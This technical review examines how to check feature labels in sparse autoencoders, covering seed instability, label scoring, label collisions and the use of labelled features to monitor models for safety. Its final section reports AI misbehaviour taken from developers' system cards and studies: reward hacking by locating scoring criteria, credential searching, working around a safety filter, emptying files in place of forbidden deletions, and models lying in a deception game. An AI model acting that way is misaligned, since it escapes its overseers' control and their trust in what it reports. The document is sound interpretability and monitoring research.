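This hardly matters for most labels. OpenAI showed GPT-4 each neuron's activations as whole numbers from 0 to 10, with 10 for the neuron's maximum. If the maximum is 5, each step is 0.5 and even the 99.9th percentile is about a third of a step, so GPT-4 would have seen nearly the same numbers. A neuron with a maximum of 0.3 is more likely to be affected, because each step is 0.03 and the 99th percentile is almost three steps. OpenAI might have chosen different excerpts for such a neuron, which could have changed its label.

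The GELU error did not attach any label to the wrong neuron. It is not evidence that the labels are false, but it could still have affected them. The published differences are for GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers. The 307,200 explained neurons are in GPT-2 XL, which has 48, so the differences had more room to build up. The correction helps anyone who recomputes the activations to interpret mismatches. Small discrepancies throughout suggest a different GELU, while a wrong index would produce a completely different pattern.

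Newer models make the word "activation" more ambiguous. Many of them, including Llama and Gemma, have gated neurons, which combine two numbers. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, a tool for studying such neurons, give the formula for one common type:

activation = Swish(x_gate) × x_in, where Swish(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x))

The neuron computes x_gate and x_in from the same input with two sets of weights. A researcher could record x_gate, Swish(x_gate), x_in or the final product and call it the activation. TransformerLens stores three of these under the easily confused names "hook_pre", "hook_pre_linear" and "hook_post".

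Even the final product can be ambiguous, because two negative factors also give a positive result. If x_gate is 1 and x_in is 1.5, the activation is 0.73 × 1.5, or about 1.1. If x_gate is −1 and x_in is −4, the activation is −0.27 × −4, also about 1.1. The neuron may be responding to very different text in the two cases.

Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron in the last layer of the language model OLMo-7B whose output weights promote the word "again". When x_gate and x_in are both positive, they saw no pattern in the text. When x_gate is positive and x_in is negative, which happens 67.7% of the time, the next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". When both are negative, which happens 17.3% of the time, "again" is often the correct next word or at least a plausible one, for example after "once".

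Labelling usually starts from the strongest activations, so it would miss the ones connected with "again", which never exceed 1.58, while the neuron's overall extremes are 3.48 and −5.12. The researchers chose this neuron as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Still, a label for a gated neuron is incomplete without the quantity and the combination of signs it describes.

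### Why a retrained SAE needs new labels

An SAE's training starts from random numbers determined by a value called a seed, and a different seed produces the features in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that shuffling an SAE's features doesn't change what the SAE does, provided the encoder and decoder are shuffled in the same way. Suppose a second training run learned exactly the same 16,384 features in a random order. Each label copied by index from the first run would have a 1 in 16,384 chance of matching its feature, so on average one label in the dictionary would be right.

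In practice, the second run also learns different features. Researchers compare two runs using the cosine similarity of their features' directions, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. They usually count two features as the same if the similarity is at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 46 degrees. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two SAEs one-to-one, using an algorithm that maximizes the total similarity. In one pair, with a similarity of 0.97, feature 1,817 in one SAE and feature 66 in the other both respond to adverbs of frequency such as "often".

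In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 to estimate how often each feature reappears across runs. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared nearly always, a smaller group almost never, and relatively few fell in between. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with three seeds on a small model and varied k, the number of features active at each token.

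| Study | Model and number of features | Test that a feature had to pass | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 | Match in one other run | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, 32,768 | Match in one other run | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | Match in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, 8,192, k = 64 | Match in both of two other runs | 64% |
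| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, 8,192, k = 128 | Match in both of two other runs | 56% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M, 8,192, k = 256 | Match in both of two other runs | 3% |

The tests differ, so the percentages are not directly comparable. The 3% partly reflects failed training, since only 21% of the features in that SAE were active often enough to study, but even among those only about 16% were stable. The older type of SAE, which penalises the total strength of the active features, is far more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of its features passed their test, though its reconstruction was less accurate. Longer training helps only up to a point. In their main setup, about 8% of the features still reappeared in almost no other run after 10 billion tokens.

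All of these runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in the seed. In practice, someone who retrains an SAE has usually changed the data or the model too, so the share of features that survive is probably lower.

Gemma Scope needs extra care because every SAE in the collection started from the same seed, as Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's researchers. Some features with the same index may therefore resemble each other across SAEs, so labels copied from the wrong SAE might appear correct if only a few are checked. *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a way to make SAEs more consistent across seeds, similarly attributes the apparent stability of a rival method to shared initialisation.

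A feature can have a high-scoring label and still not appear in another run. Paulo and Belrose found one feature in only one of two runs, although its label, "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", scored 0.865 out of 1. Its closest match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and a label about characters embedded in longer words. The wording of a label does give some indication of whether its feature is stable. In the GPT-2 study, 38.9% of the labels for unstable features mentioned substrings, compared with 11.3% for stable ones, and GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy using only the labels.

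Lim and colleagues predicted which features would be stable without training several SAEs. Six simple statistics from a single run gave an AUC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for how often a feature is active. The best single predictor was crowding, a feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. More crowded features were more stable, though the researchers had expected the opposite. The publisher of a dictionary could use such predictions to mark the labels that are likely to outlast the current version.

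Anyone who must carry labels over to a new SAE should match features by direction, then confirm that the paired features are active on the same tokens. In the study by Lim and colleagues, the activations of matched pairs had a median correlation of 0.90, while those of second-best matches had almost no correlation. Features without a match should stay unlabeled. Labeling the new SAE from scratch is usually simpler. At the $200 per million features that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues reported, labeling 16,384 features would cost a little over $3.

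### The identity checklist

1. Compare the full name of the model, including its generation, its size and whether it is the base or chat version. Check that `W_dec.shape[1]` equals its width.
2. Compare the whole hook point string, not just the layer number.
3. Compare the whole path of the SAE file, including the L0. If the name is an alias such as "canonical", find out which file it loads. A file hash, a short fingerprint of the contents, settles the question when the publisher provides one.
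4. Note how the SAE scales its inputs and which threshold it applies. For a gated neuron, note which quantity the label describes.
5. Confirm that the label file belongs to this SAE, that its highest index fits the number of features, and that both start counting from 0.
6. Reproduce a few published numbers. Choose three features, one of them with a high index, and take a passage from each feature's page that shows its activations. Run the passages through the model and the SAE, starting the text at the same point, and compare the results. Then look up the same three indices in the label file and check that the labels match those on the pages.

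The last step takes a few minutes and tests nearly everything above it at once. When the numbers disagree, the pattern suggests where to look:

| What the comparison shows | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The same tokens, with every value off by the same factor | Scaling of the inputs |
| The same tokens, with small differences throughout | A different version of the activation function, or rounding |
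| The same tokens, plus many weak extra activations | ReLU in place of a threshold, or a chat model in place of the base model |
| No activation, or activation on unrelated tokens | Wrong file, hook point or index |
| Matching activations, but labels that belong to other features | Wrong or shifted label file |

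## Testing whether a feature's label is right

The label "wine" may be false even when it is attached to the feature that the labelling model described. A label is a prediction that the feature will be active, or "fire", on text that fits the label and inactive on other text. Tests of labels differ mainly in which texts they use, and the same label can pass one test and fail another.

### Choosing excerpts and writing the label

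The text sample used for automated labelling limits which features can get a label. When Paulo and colleagues cut their sample into passages of 256 tokens, 15% of the features in one large SAE for Gemma 2 9B never fired. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, 5% never fired.

The next step is to choose which excerpts to give the labelling model. Two features from the same study show opposite ways this can go wrong. The numbers are detection scores, the share of correct answers on a test where guessing would score about 0.5.

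| Label from the strongest activations | Score | Label from the whole range of activations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept of a buffer | 0.74 | Buffers, zones and cushions, or "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" | 0.93 |
| Food, often leftovers | 0.89 | Words near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity | 0.54 |

The first feature apparently responds to the letters "buff", but this is visible only in excerpts where the feature activates more weakly. For the second feature, the weaker excerpts made the pattern harder to see, and the model wrote a label that fits almost any English sentence. No single rule for choosing excerpts would have worked for both features.

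The prompt can also affect which meanings a label includes. Paulo and colleagues told the labelling model to be concise and not to list alternative interpretations, and allowed it to leave out uninformative examples. These instructions are sensible for a feature with one meaning, but if a feature has two unrelated meanings, they make the label more likely to mention only one.

### Scoring the label

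A second language model then uses the label to predict where the feature fires. In detection scoring, the model reads a few excerpts at a time and predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in each. In fuzzing, it reads excerpts with some words marked and predicts whether those words activated the feature. Paulo and colleagues tested each label on 100 excerpts that did not activate the feature and 100 that did, including ten from each tenth of the feature's range of activation strengths.

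Labels assigned to features at random had a median score of 0.51 on both the detection and fuzzing tests. Real labels had a median of 0.74 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing, but a quarter of them scored below 0.63 on detection, not far above guessing.

A label's fuzzing and detection scores can disagree sharply. One feature's label described verbs that link a subject to additional information, and it scored 0.90 for fuzzing and 0.43 for detection. The feature fired on phrases such as "is needed", so the scoring model recognised the right words when it saw them marked. Without the marks, it could not tell which of the many sentences with such verbs would activate the feature, because the label was far too vague about the context.

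Fuzzing and detection scores agree only roughly with human judgment. When human raters judged how well 81 labels fitted, their ranking correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing and 0.59 with detection, where 1 would mean the same order. The scores are good enough to compare two labelling methods over hundreds of features, but they can easily be wrong about a single label.

Checking labels also costs much more than writing them. At the prices Paulo and colleagues give, 100,000 labels cost about $20 to write, $588 to score by detection and $676 to score by fuzzing. A publisher on a budget may well score only a sample.

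Both tests look at the text that goes into the model, and some features are easier to describe by what comes out. One feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation, but its label scored only 0.6 for detection because the texts that activate it have no simple pattern. For such features, Paulo and colleagues devised intervention scoring. They strengthen the feature while the model writes, and another language model estimates how probable the label is, given the resulting text:

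S = average log p(label | text with the feature strengthened) − average log p(label | ordinary text)

If the label has a probability of 1% after ordinary text and 4% after the altered text, S is ln 4, or about 1.39. Comparisons are fair only between interventions of equal strength, measured by how far they shift the model's predictions. A strong enough intervention can make any model repeat itself, and repetitive text is easy to describe.

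In their data, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. A poor detection or fuzzing score may therefore mean that the label describes the wrong side of the feature, but it may also mean that the feature has no simple meaning. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) makes a similar point about scores that depend on a written label, and proposes measuring a feature's interpretability without one.

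### Why a label that is too broad can score well

Take the invented "wine" feature again, which fires on any text about France but most strongly on French wine. Suppose someone scores this label on ten excerpts that activate the feature and ten that do not:

| Activating excerpts | Other excerpts | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest ten, all about French wine | Random text, none of it about wine | 20 of 20 |
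| Ten from the whole range, three of them about wine | Random text, none of it about wine | 13 of 20 |
| Ten from the whole range, three of them about wine | Ten about Italian and Californian wine | 3 of 20 |

Every row uses the same label and feature. Random text is an easy test because it rarely contains the cases that would expose a wrong label. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that if a feature fires on a word only in one context, random excerpts will hardly ever contain that word in a different one.

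Testing a label on equal numbers of activating and non-activating excerpts also hides how rarely the feature fires on text that fits the label. Most features fire on less than 0.1% of text. Suppose a feature fires on 100 of 100,000 excerpts, and its label is right for 90% of the excerpts of each kind, giving a detection score of 0.90. The label then fits 90 of the activating excerpts and 9,990 of the others, so the feature fires on less than 1% of the excerpts that the label fits. Anyone who relied on this feature to find text on the topic would miss nearly all of it.

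In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) report that automated labels tend to be too broad and to overlook features with several meanings. They tested each label on sentences that resemble the activating ones but leave the feature inactive, and these tests exposed biases in existing methods. They also found that labels improved when written as a set of components instead of a single phrase, and when refined through a branching series of revisions.

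Searching for counterexamples is especially useful when a label is abstract. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that seemed to represent reasoning. They inserted tokens into texts and had a language model look for cases that contradicted the label. They concluded that such features can follow simple cues that accompany reasoning. A feature that fires on "therefore" would look like a reasoning feature in most collections of solved problems.

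### Fifty labels checked by hand

In a 2026 report, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared the labels of the first 50 features of a Gemma 2 2B SAE with their own reading of each feature. The labels came from Delphi, the software that grew out of the pipeline by Paulo and colleagues, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the labelling model. They judged that 19 of the 50 failed:

| Problem | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
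| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A label with long lists of tokens missed a pattern of paragraph breaks |
| Describes the input when the feature is about the output | 7 | A feature anticipates a next word related to applications, but the label describes the words before it |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u" |
| Unusable | 3 | 89 words about weekdays and times, where 14 were enough |

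The 38% failure rate includes labels that are true but badly written, so it is not an error rate. Two of the 50 labels were wrong, or 4%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 13%. In an SAE with 16,384 features, 4% would be about 655 wrong labels. Counting the seven labels that misdescribe what a feature is for would raise the error rate to 18%. The verdicts also depend on the researchers' own criteria.

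They then asked whether careful people could do better. Interpretability researchers wrote labels for 27 features after testing prompts and steering the model, which means strengthening or weakening a feature to change the output. They expected these labels to be more accurate, but the labels scored worse:

| Who wrote the label | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 58.0% | 58.9% |
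| An AI agent that could run experiments | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% |

Delphi labeled one feature "The phrase 'so far'", and that label scored 97.5% for detection. The human label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that qualifications like these confuse the scoring model. They also suspect that many features have no accurate one-sentence description, so no label for them could score very well.

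A third measure, embedding scoring, supports the first explanation. It compares the meaning of a label with the meaning of the excerpts, without asking for a yes-or-no answer. The human labels scored 85.9%, close to Delphi's 87.5%. They apparently identified the right subject but were hard for Claude Haiku 4.5 to apply as a rule. This is weak evidence because it comes from only 27 features and one scoring model.

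The AI agent's behavior is a better reason for caution. It could test hypotheses and steer the model, but in one run it reworded a label 45 times to gain 2% and investigated nothing further. A simple program that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both Delphi and the agent. The scores are useful for finding bad labels, but picking the best-scoring version of each label tends to produce short descriptions of the easy cases.

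### The coffee feature that fires on "coffin"

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's published results on SAE features. They used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, with 32 public SAEs, one for each layer. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the features' labels.

The basic method worked for feature 9463 in layer 18, which was labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". The feature fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers strengthened it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

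Feature 30028 in layer 29 was labelled "references to coffee", but it also fired on "coffin". The researchers then suppressed it and gave the model the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The unaltered model wrote about a coffin, while the altered one used words such as "casket". Both the feature's activity and its effect on the output showed that the label was wrong and that the feature follows the letters "coff".

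A feature labelled as about Morocco also fired on "morsel" and "morals", and one labelled as about exposure to hazards or influential experiences fired on photographic exposure. Random excerpts would seldom reveal this, since few of them mention morsels or photography, but a person who tried a few words with similar spellings would find it in minutes.

Some wrong labels are even easier to catch because the feature fires on far more tokens than its label suggests. A feature in layer 15 has a label about climate change and its impacts, but it is active on 96.67% of all tokens. Ronge and colleagues list six features that are active on more than 90% of tokens, with labels that range from programming symbols to institutional accountability. The labelling software can easily record the share of tokens on which a feature fires, and anyone can compare it with the label before running a more demanding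 test.

The researchers chose these examples to show what can go wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how common such errors are. We also can't always tell from them which part failed. The label for exposure may be too narrow, or the feature may combine several meanings that happen to share a word.

### Similar scores from a model that has learned nothing

A label can also score highly when the model has learned little or nothing from text. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. The copies had learned nothing from text, except in one version that kept the trained word representations. The researchers then labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

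In many settings, the trained and random models got similar scores, especially among the larger models. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that replaced a word's input to the model with new random noise each time the word appeared.

One possible explanation is that a random network still receives the same input each time a given word appears, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word. The label "the word 'span'" is then true and very easy to score. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* makes this argument. The commenter accepts the result as valid but attributes part of it to the labelling method, which works best on single-token features, and notes that all three sample features the paper showed for its random models were of this kind.

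The same thread quotes a 2023 test by Anthropic on a small model with random weights. Many of the features fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and the researchers could not find interpretations that made much sense for the others.

Heap and colleagues' own data fit this reply. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Entropy is 0 bits for a feature that fires on one token and 3 bits for one that fires equally on eight. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the random models it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. They conclude that a high average score alone does not show that an SAE has found something the model learned, but they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

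Both sides can be right, and neither claims that the labels are false. If a feature in an untrained model fires only on "span", then "span" is its correct label, but its good score is not evidence that the model has learned a concept.

The scores also depend on which part is random. When Paulo and colleagues left the language model intact and used an SAE with random weights, its labels scored only 0.54 to 0.55. The SAE seems to pick up the single-token patterns during its own training, whether or not the language model has learned anything.

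Other tests check whether an SAE finds the right features. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built artificial data with known features. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. A label can therefore accurately describe an SAE feature that doesn't correspond to any single thing in the original model.

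### One label on 101 features

A label can be true and still fail to identify its feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, May 2026) counted repeated labels in a public collection of 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. An expert had labeled the features by hand, using only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", appeared on 101 features.

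McCann measures how much a label identifies with a formula from information theory:

I = log₂ N − Σ (nₐ / N) × log₂ nₐ

Here N is the number of features, nₐ is the number with label a, and the sum runs over all labels. The first term is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single out one feature. The second is the average number still needed after someone has read the label.

Suppose there are four features, two labelled "plural nouns" and two labelled "French wine". Then

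I = log₂ 4 − (2/4 × log₂ 2 + 2/4 × log₂ 2) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit

The label answers one of the two questions. If three features were labelled "plural nouns" and one "French wine", the mutual information I would be 2 − 3/4 × 1.585, or about 0.81 bits. With four different labels, it would be the full 2 bits.

For the 722 features, the labels provide 6.65 of a maximum 9.50 bits, or 70%. The missing 2.85 bits leave a reader about as uncertain as if they had to choose among seven equally likely features.

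The label "plural nouns" is ambiguous, even though it may be accurate for all 101 features that carry it. Those features are spread over 18 places in the two models, and the expert's notes record differences between them, such as "algebra contexts" for one and "multiple languages" for another. Saying that a model "used its plural-noun feature" therefore doesn't identify which feature is meant. A report can avoid this ambiguity by giving the model, the layer and the feature's number.

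The 82.1% probably does not apply to whole dictionaries. Nearly all of the most common labels in the collection are about singular and plural nouns, verbs or pronouns, so the collection covers a narrow area of grammar. McCann expects automated labels to collide more often but has not measured this. Longer labels could make exact repeats rarer but still leave features hard to tell apart.

Ronge and colleagues found three features labeled "references to coffee", in layers 6, 19 and 29, that fired on different words and had different effects on the output. In layer 18, they found five features whose labels all mentioned coffee but were worded differently. They chose ten terms to fit each label, such as "WiFi" for the one about cafés. The intended feature responded most strongly for only two of the five groups of terms. Counting identical labels would have found no collision in that layer, because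 no two of the five labels were the same.

Detection scores cannot reveal this, because a scoring model sees one feature at a time. McCann proposes discrimination scoring, which compares a feature with its neighbours:

1. Find the features that fire on most of the same texts as the one under test, for example the closest eight.
2. For each neighbour, collect pairs of texts. The tested feature fires only on the first text of the pair, and the neighbour only on the second.
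3. Give a language model the label and ask how likely the tested feature is to fire on each text.
4. Count how often the first text gets the higher probability.

If one feature fires on plural nouns in algebra and its neighbour on plural nouns in recipes, the label "plural nouns" will score about 0.5, while "plural nouns in algebra" should score close to 1. McCann estimates that scoring labels this way would take roughly 32 times as much work as a detection score, and has not yet tried it on real labels. Paulo and colleagues report that earlier work found many labels could not distinguish between similar features, which gives the idea some support.

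McCann's alternative, which takes less work, is to divide the detection score by the number of features that share the label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns", a label shared by 101 features, would become about 0.009, which makes an accurate label look worthless. Publishing the detection score alongside the number of features that share the label would be clearer.

### Matched features that never fire

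Researchers can also name a feature by starting from a concept, such as astronomy. They find the direction that represents the concept in the model's activations, then give the concept's name to the SAE feature with the closest direction. Bal tested in July 2026 whether features matched this way fire when the concept is present (*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*).

Most of the work used a tiny artificial model that compresses 32 known concepts into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained a good SAE and a deliberately poor one on it, matched a feature to each of the 22 concepts, and presented each concept alone 500 times. A smaller test used a published SAE for GPT-2 Small.

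| SAE | Matched features that never fired |
|---|---|
| Artificial model, good SAE | 2 of 22 |
| Artificial model, poor SAE | 17 of 22 |
| Artificial model, poor SAE, repeated with stricter controls | 3 of 18 |
| GPT-2 Small | 1 of 7 |

The figure of 17 of 22 probably overstates how often a good match fails. Bal's abstract implies that all 17 had passed the usual standard for a match, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. But SAEs with the same settings as the poor one passed it for only 11% of the concepts on average, which would be two or three of the 22, and Bal names only one of the 17 as having passed, at 0.92. Most of the 17 were therefore probably weak matches. The repeated run is a better guide to how often a good match fails. In that run, 18 concepts had a match that passed, and three of those features never fired.

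The two failures in the good SAE are more surprising, because both had a similarity above 0.999. They occurred because the artificial model had saved space by storing two concepts in opposite directions along the same line. Suppose one concept adds +1 along the line and the other adds −1. The SAE learns a single feature for the line, and its ReLU turns the negative value into zero, so the feature fires for the first concept and never for the second. The usual matching procedure ignores the sign, so it counts the feature as a nearly perfect match for both.

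Such a feature is useless for monitoring the second concept but works well for steering. When Bal pushed it in the negative direction, the second concept's output rose 310 times as much as the average change in the others. Removing the feature had no effect because it was already inactive. All five opposite pairs that Bal found across the two SAEs showed the same pattern, with ratios from 143 to 310.

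Steering can also fail to produce the expected output when a feature's label seems clear. Ronge and colleagues strengthened a feature labelled "mentions of tennis and related terms" and had Llama complete "My favorite sport is". At the lower setting, the answer changed from baseball to soccer, with no mention of tennis. At twice that setting, the model discussed tennis, then moved on to other sports. A feature may pass a monitoring test but fail a steering test, or the reverse, so each use needs its own test.

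Bal's audit is small. The final results for the artificial model come from one training run of each SAE. In GPT-2, Bal tested 83 concepts at one layer, with eight prompts that contained each concept and eight that did not. Only seven concepts had a match, even with the standard lowered to 0.5. One of the seven failed, a rate of 14% with a 95% interval of about 3% to 51%. The audit shows that a close match can fail and explains one way this happens, but it does not establish how often it happens in large models.

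The GPT-2 test also showed that one feature was the closest match for eight of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. A researcher who names features by matching could have given it any of those eight names, depending on which concept they tried first.

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a language model to describe a feature directly from its decoder direction, with no text examples. The method works on features the model has not seen before and on separately trained SAEs, and it avoids the difficult choice of excerpts. But the decoder direction only shows what a feature adds to the model's activations, while the encoder determines when the feature fires. A label based on the direction alone could describe the feature's effect correctly and still be wrong about when it fires, so it needs to be tested on real text.

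### Which test for which use

How much testing a label needs depends on what someone wants to do with it.

| Use of the label | What to test | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a dictionary | Detection and fuzzing, with excerpts from the whole range of strengths | Scores near 0.5, or a specific topic on a feature that fires on most tokens |
| Interpreting a feature that has just fired | A random sample of its activations, including weak ones | The label does not fit many of them |
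| Raising an alarm when a topic comes up | New texts about the topic in varied wording, and near misses such as "coffin" for coffee | The feature stays silent on the topic or fires on the near misses |
| Saying that one particular feature was involved | Discrimination scoring against its closest neighbours | A score near 0.5 against any of them |
| Steering the model | Strengthening and weakening the feature at several settings, with the correct sign | The output does not change in the way the label predicts |
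| Claiming that the model has learned a concept | The same scores for a copy of the model with random weights | Similar scores, or a feature that fires on a single token |

When an alarm relies on a feature, the number of test texts matters as much as their variety. A feature that fires on all 30 test texts about a topic could still miss up to about 10% of such texts, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 texts with no misses. Few people will do this for a whole dictionary, but it is feasible for the handful of features that an alarm depends on.

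## Using feature labels to judge a model's safety

A wrong label in a public dictionary does little harm until someone uses it to decide whether a model is safe. Usually a researcher searches the dictionary for a word such as "deception" and keeps the matching features. A program then flags any output on which those features fire, and the developer may cite them in a report as evidence of what was happening inside the model. Readers of the report see a phrase such as "strategic manipulation" beside a passage of text, often with little information about how the feature got that name.

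### What a keyword search finds

The results of a search over feature labels depend on which model wrote the labels. Neuronpedia lists two labels for feature 1491 of a GPT-2 Small SAE that reads the residual stream entering block 9. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote "phrases related to technical issues or potential problems", while GPT-4o mini wrote "terms related to safety and security issues". Someone who searches for "safety" will find the feature only if the search covers the second label.

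The output words the feature promotes most strongly include "problems", "errors", "injuries" and "defects". They fit GPT-3.5 Turbo's label a little better, though they reflect the feature's effect on the output, not the text that activates it. The feature is active on 1.372% of tokens, about one in 73, so an alarm based on it would probably go off in most documents of a few pages, whichever label is right.

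Even a careful labelling model can produce poor search results when the thing sought is rare. Suppose that 20 of the 16,384 features in an invented dictionary track deception. The labelling model recognises 15 of them, and it wrongly gives a deception label to 0.1% of the other 16,364, or about 16. A search for "deception" returns about 31 features, and the share that are right is

15 / (15 + 16.4) ≈ 0.48

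Even an error rate of 0.1% produces many false matches relative to correct ones, because there are more than 800 unrelated features for every one that tracks deception. Halving the error rate would raise the share of deception labels that are correct to 65%. Recognising all 20 deception features while making the same number of false matches would raise it only to 55%.

A researcher can test 31 features by hand and discard the wrong ones. If nobody does, and each of the 16 wrong features fires on 1% of ordinary transcripts independently of the others, an alarm connected to all of them will flag about 15% of ordinary transcripts. The five features that the search missed are harder to deal with because nothing in the results points to them. Searching for synonyms may find some, but it won't find a feature labelled "formal speeches", however well that feature tracks lying.

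### Labelled features in developers' reports

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic chose features by how they responded to text instead of relying on a keyword search. It used them to monitor the model during reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for completing tasks:

1. A program built pairs of contrasting texts for a list of concepts, including deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). Anthropic used the pairs to find matching features, and added others that its researchers had noticed while reading transcripts.
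2. For each sampled transcript, the program recorded every chosen feature's highest activation. It flagged the transcript if that value was in the top 1% compared with a reference set.
3. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups where the feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, for example because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.
4. Researchers read the most worrying groups.

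The filtering is necessary because a label such as "deception" can accurately describe a feature that fires whenever the model reads a story about a con artist. About 1% of transcripts like those in the reference set will also exceed the threshold for any given feature and be flagged, even if nothing is wrong with them. Anthropic does not report how often the whole process raises false alarms or misses cases.

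In one flagged episode, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" fired as the model searched the file system for the criteria that would determine its score, which it eventually found. Anyone can confirm this from the transcript, so reviewers needed the label only to find the episode. In another, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired. Anthropic concluded that the model "internally represents as morally wrong" the restriction it was ignoring. Presumably Anthropic meant that ignoring the restriction was wrong. That conclusion depends much more on the label, because nothing in the model's actions shows guilt.

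Anthropic also tested some features by steering, which means strengthening or weakening them. In one session, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given, and a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. Weakening the feature made the model continue the task by ordinary means. Strengthening it also reduced the search for credentials, because the model more often called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate strengthening increased bad behaviour and stronger steering reduced it. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the act and disapproval of it. The label may well be accurate, but a reader who took it to mean that strengthening the feature would make the model act less safely would have been wrong in this session.

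A label about rule-breaking does not show whether the model believes it is doing something wrong. In one case, a safety filter blocked a dangerous setting in a script, and the model planned to have the user add the setting later. Features for secrecy and policy violations fired, although the text mentioned neither. Anthropic compared these features with descriptions from a second method, which puts activations into words, and the descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, but not a belief that doing so was wrong.

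In the system card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that one group of features for awareness of being tested fired for relevant reasons on about one in 1,000 training transcripts. In those transcripts, the model usually also wrote that it might be in a test, which is good independent support for the label.

Feature evidence seems to play a smaller role in a more recent report, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Its analysis of model internals takes up about four pages, compared with more than thirty for Mythos Preview, and is part of a section on how reliable the alignment assessment is. The summary of the alignment findings relies on behavioural tests, monitoring of internal use and outside testing.

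### Features labelled "deception" during a lie

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested whether features with deception labels fire when a model lies to win a game. They adapted Secret Hitler, a party game in which a hidden leader wins by getting elected. The model receives a made-up history of five rounds, the secret role of Fascist Leader, and an instruction to play ruthlessly to win. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them. In the sixth round, the other players ask the model directly which side it is on.

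All 38 models with reported results lied at least once. Each model had 2 to 30 trials. Grok 3 lied in two of its ten trials, while the strongest models lied every time.

To look inside a model, DeLeeuw and colleagues searched Gemma Scope labels for words such as "deception", "dishonesty", "manipulation" and "falsehood". They then checked the features they had found while a Gemma 2 model processed examples of lying:

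| Feature | Label | During most of the lies |
|---|---|---|
| 5665 | Secrecy in interactions | Active |
| 14971 | Deception and betrayal | Inactive |
| 1741 | Falsehoods in political speech | Inactive |
| 6442 | Deception and manipulation | Inactive |
| 10248 | Misinformation in news contexts | Inactive |

These features were also mostly inactive on examples from an earlier study in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader, hid its use of inside information. GPT-4 had written those lies, so Gemma was only processing them as input.

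The result is hard to check. DeLeeuw and colleagues give no activation counts, and they list the features by number without saying which layer they come from. They call the model "Gemma 2 8B", a size Google did not release (they probably mean 9B). An appendix says that features 14971, 1741 and 5665 were "consistently flagged". This may mean that the keyword search kept finding them, but it could also mean that they fired, which would contradict the main result.

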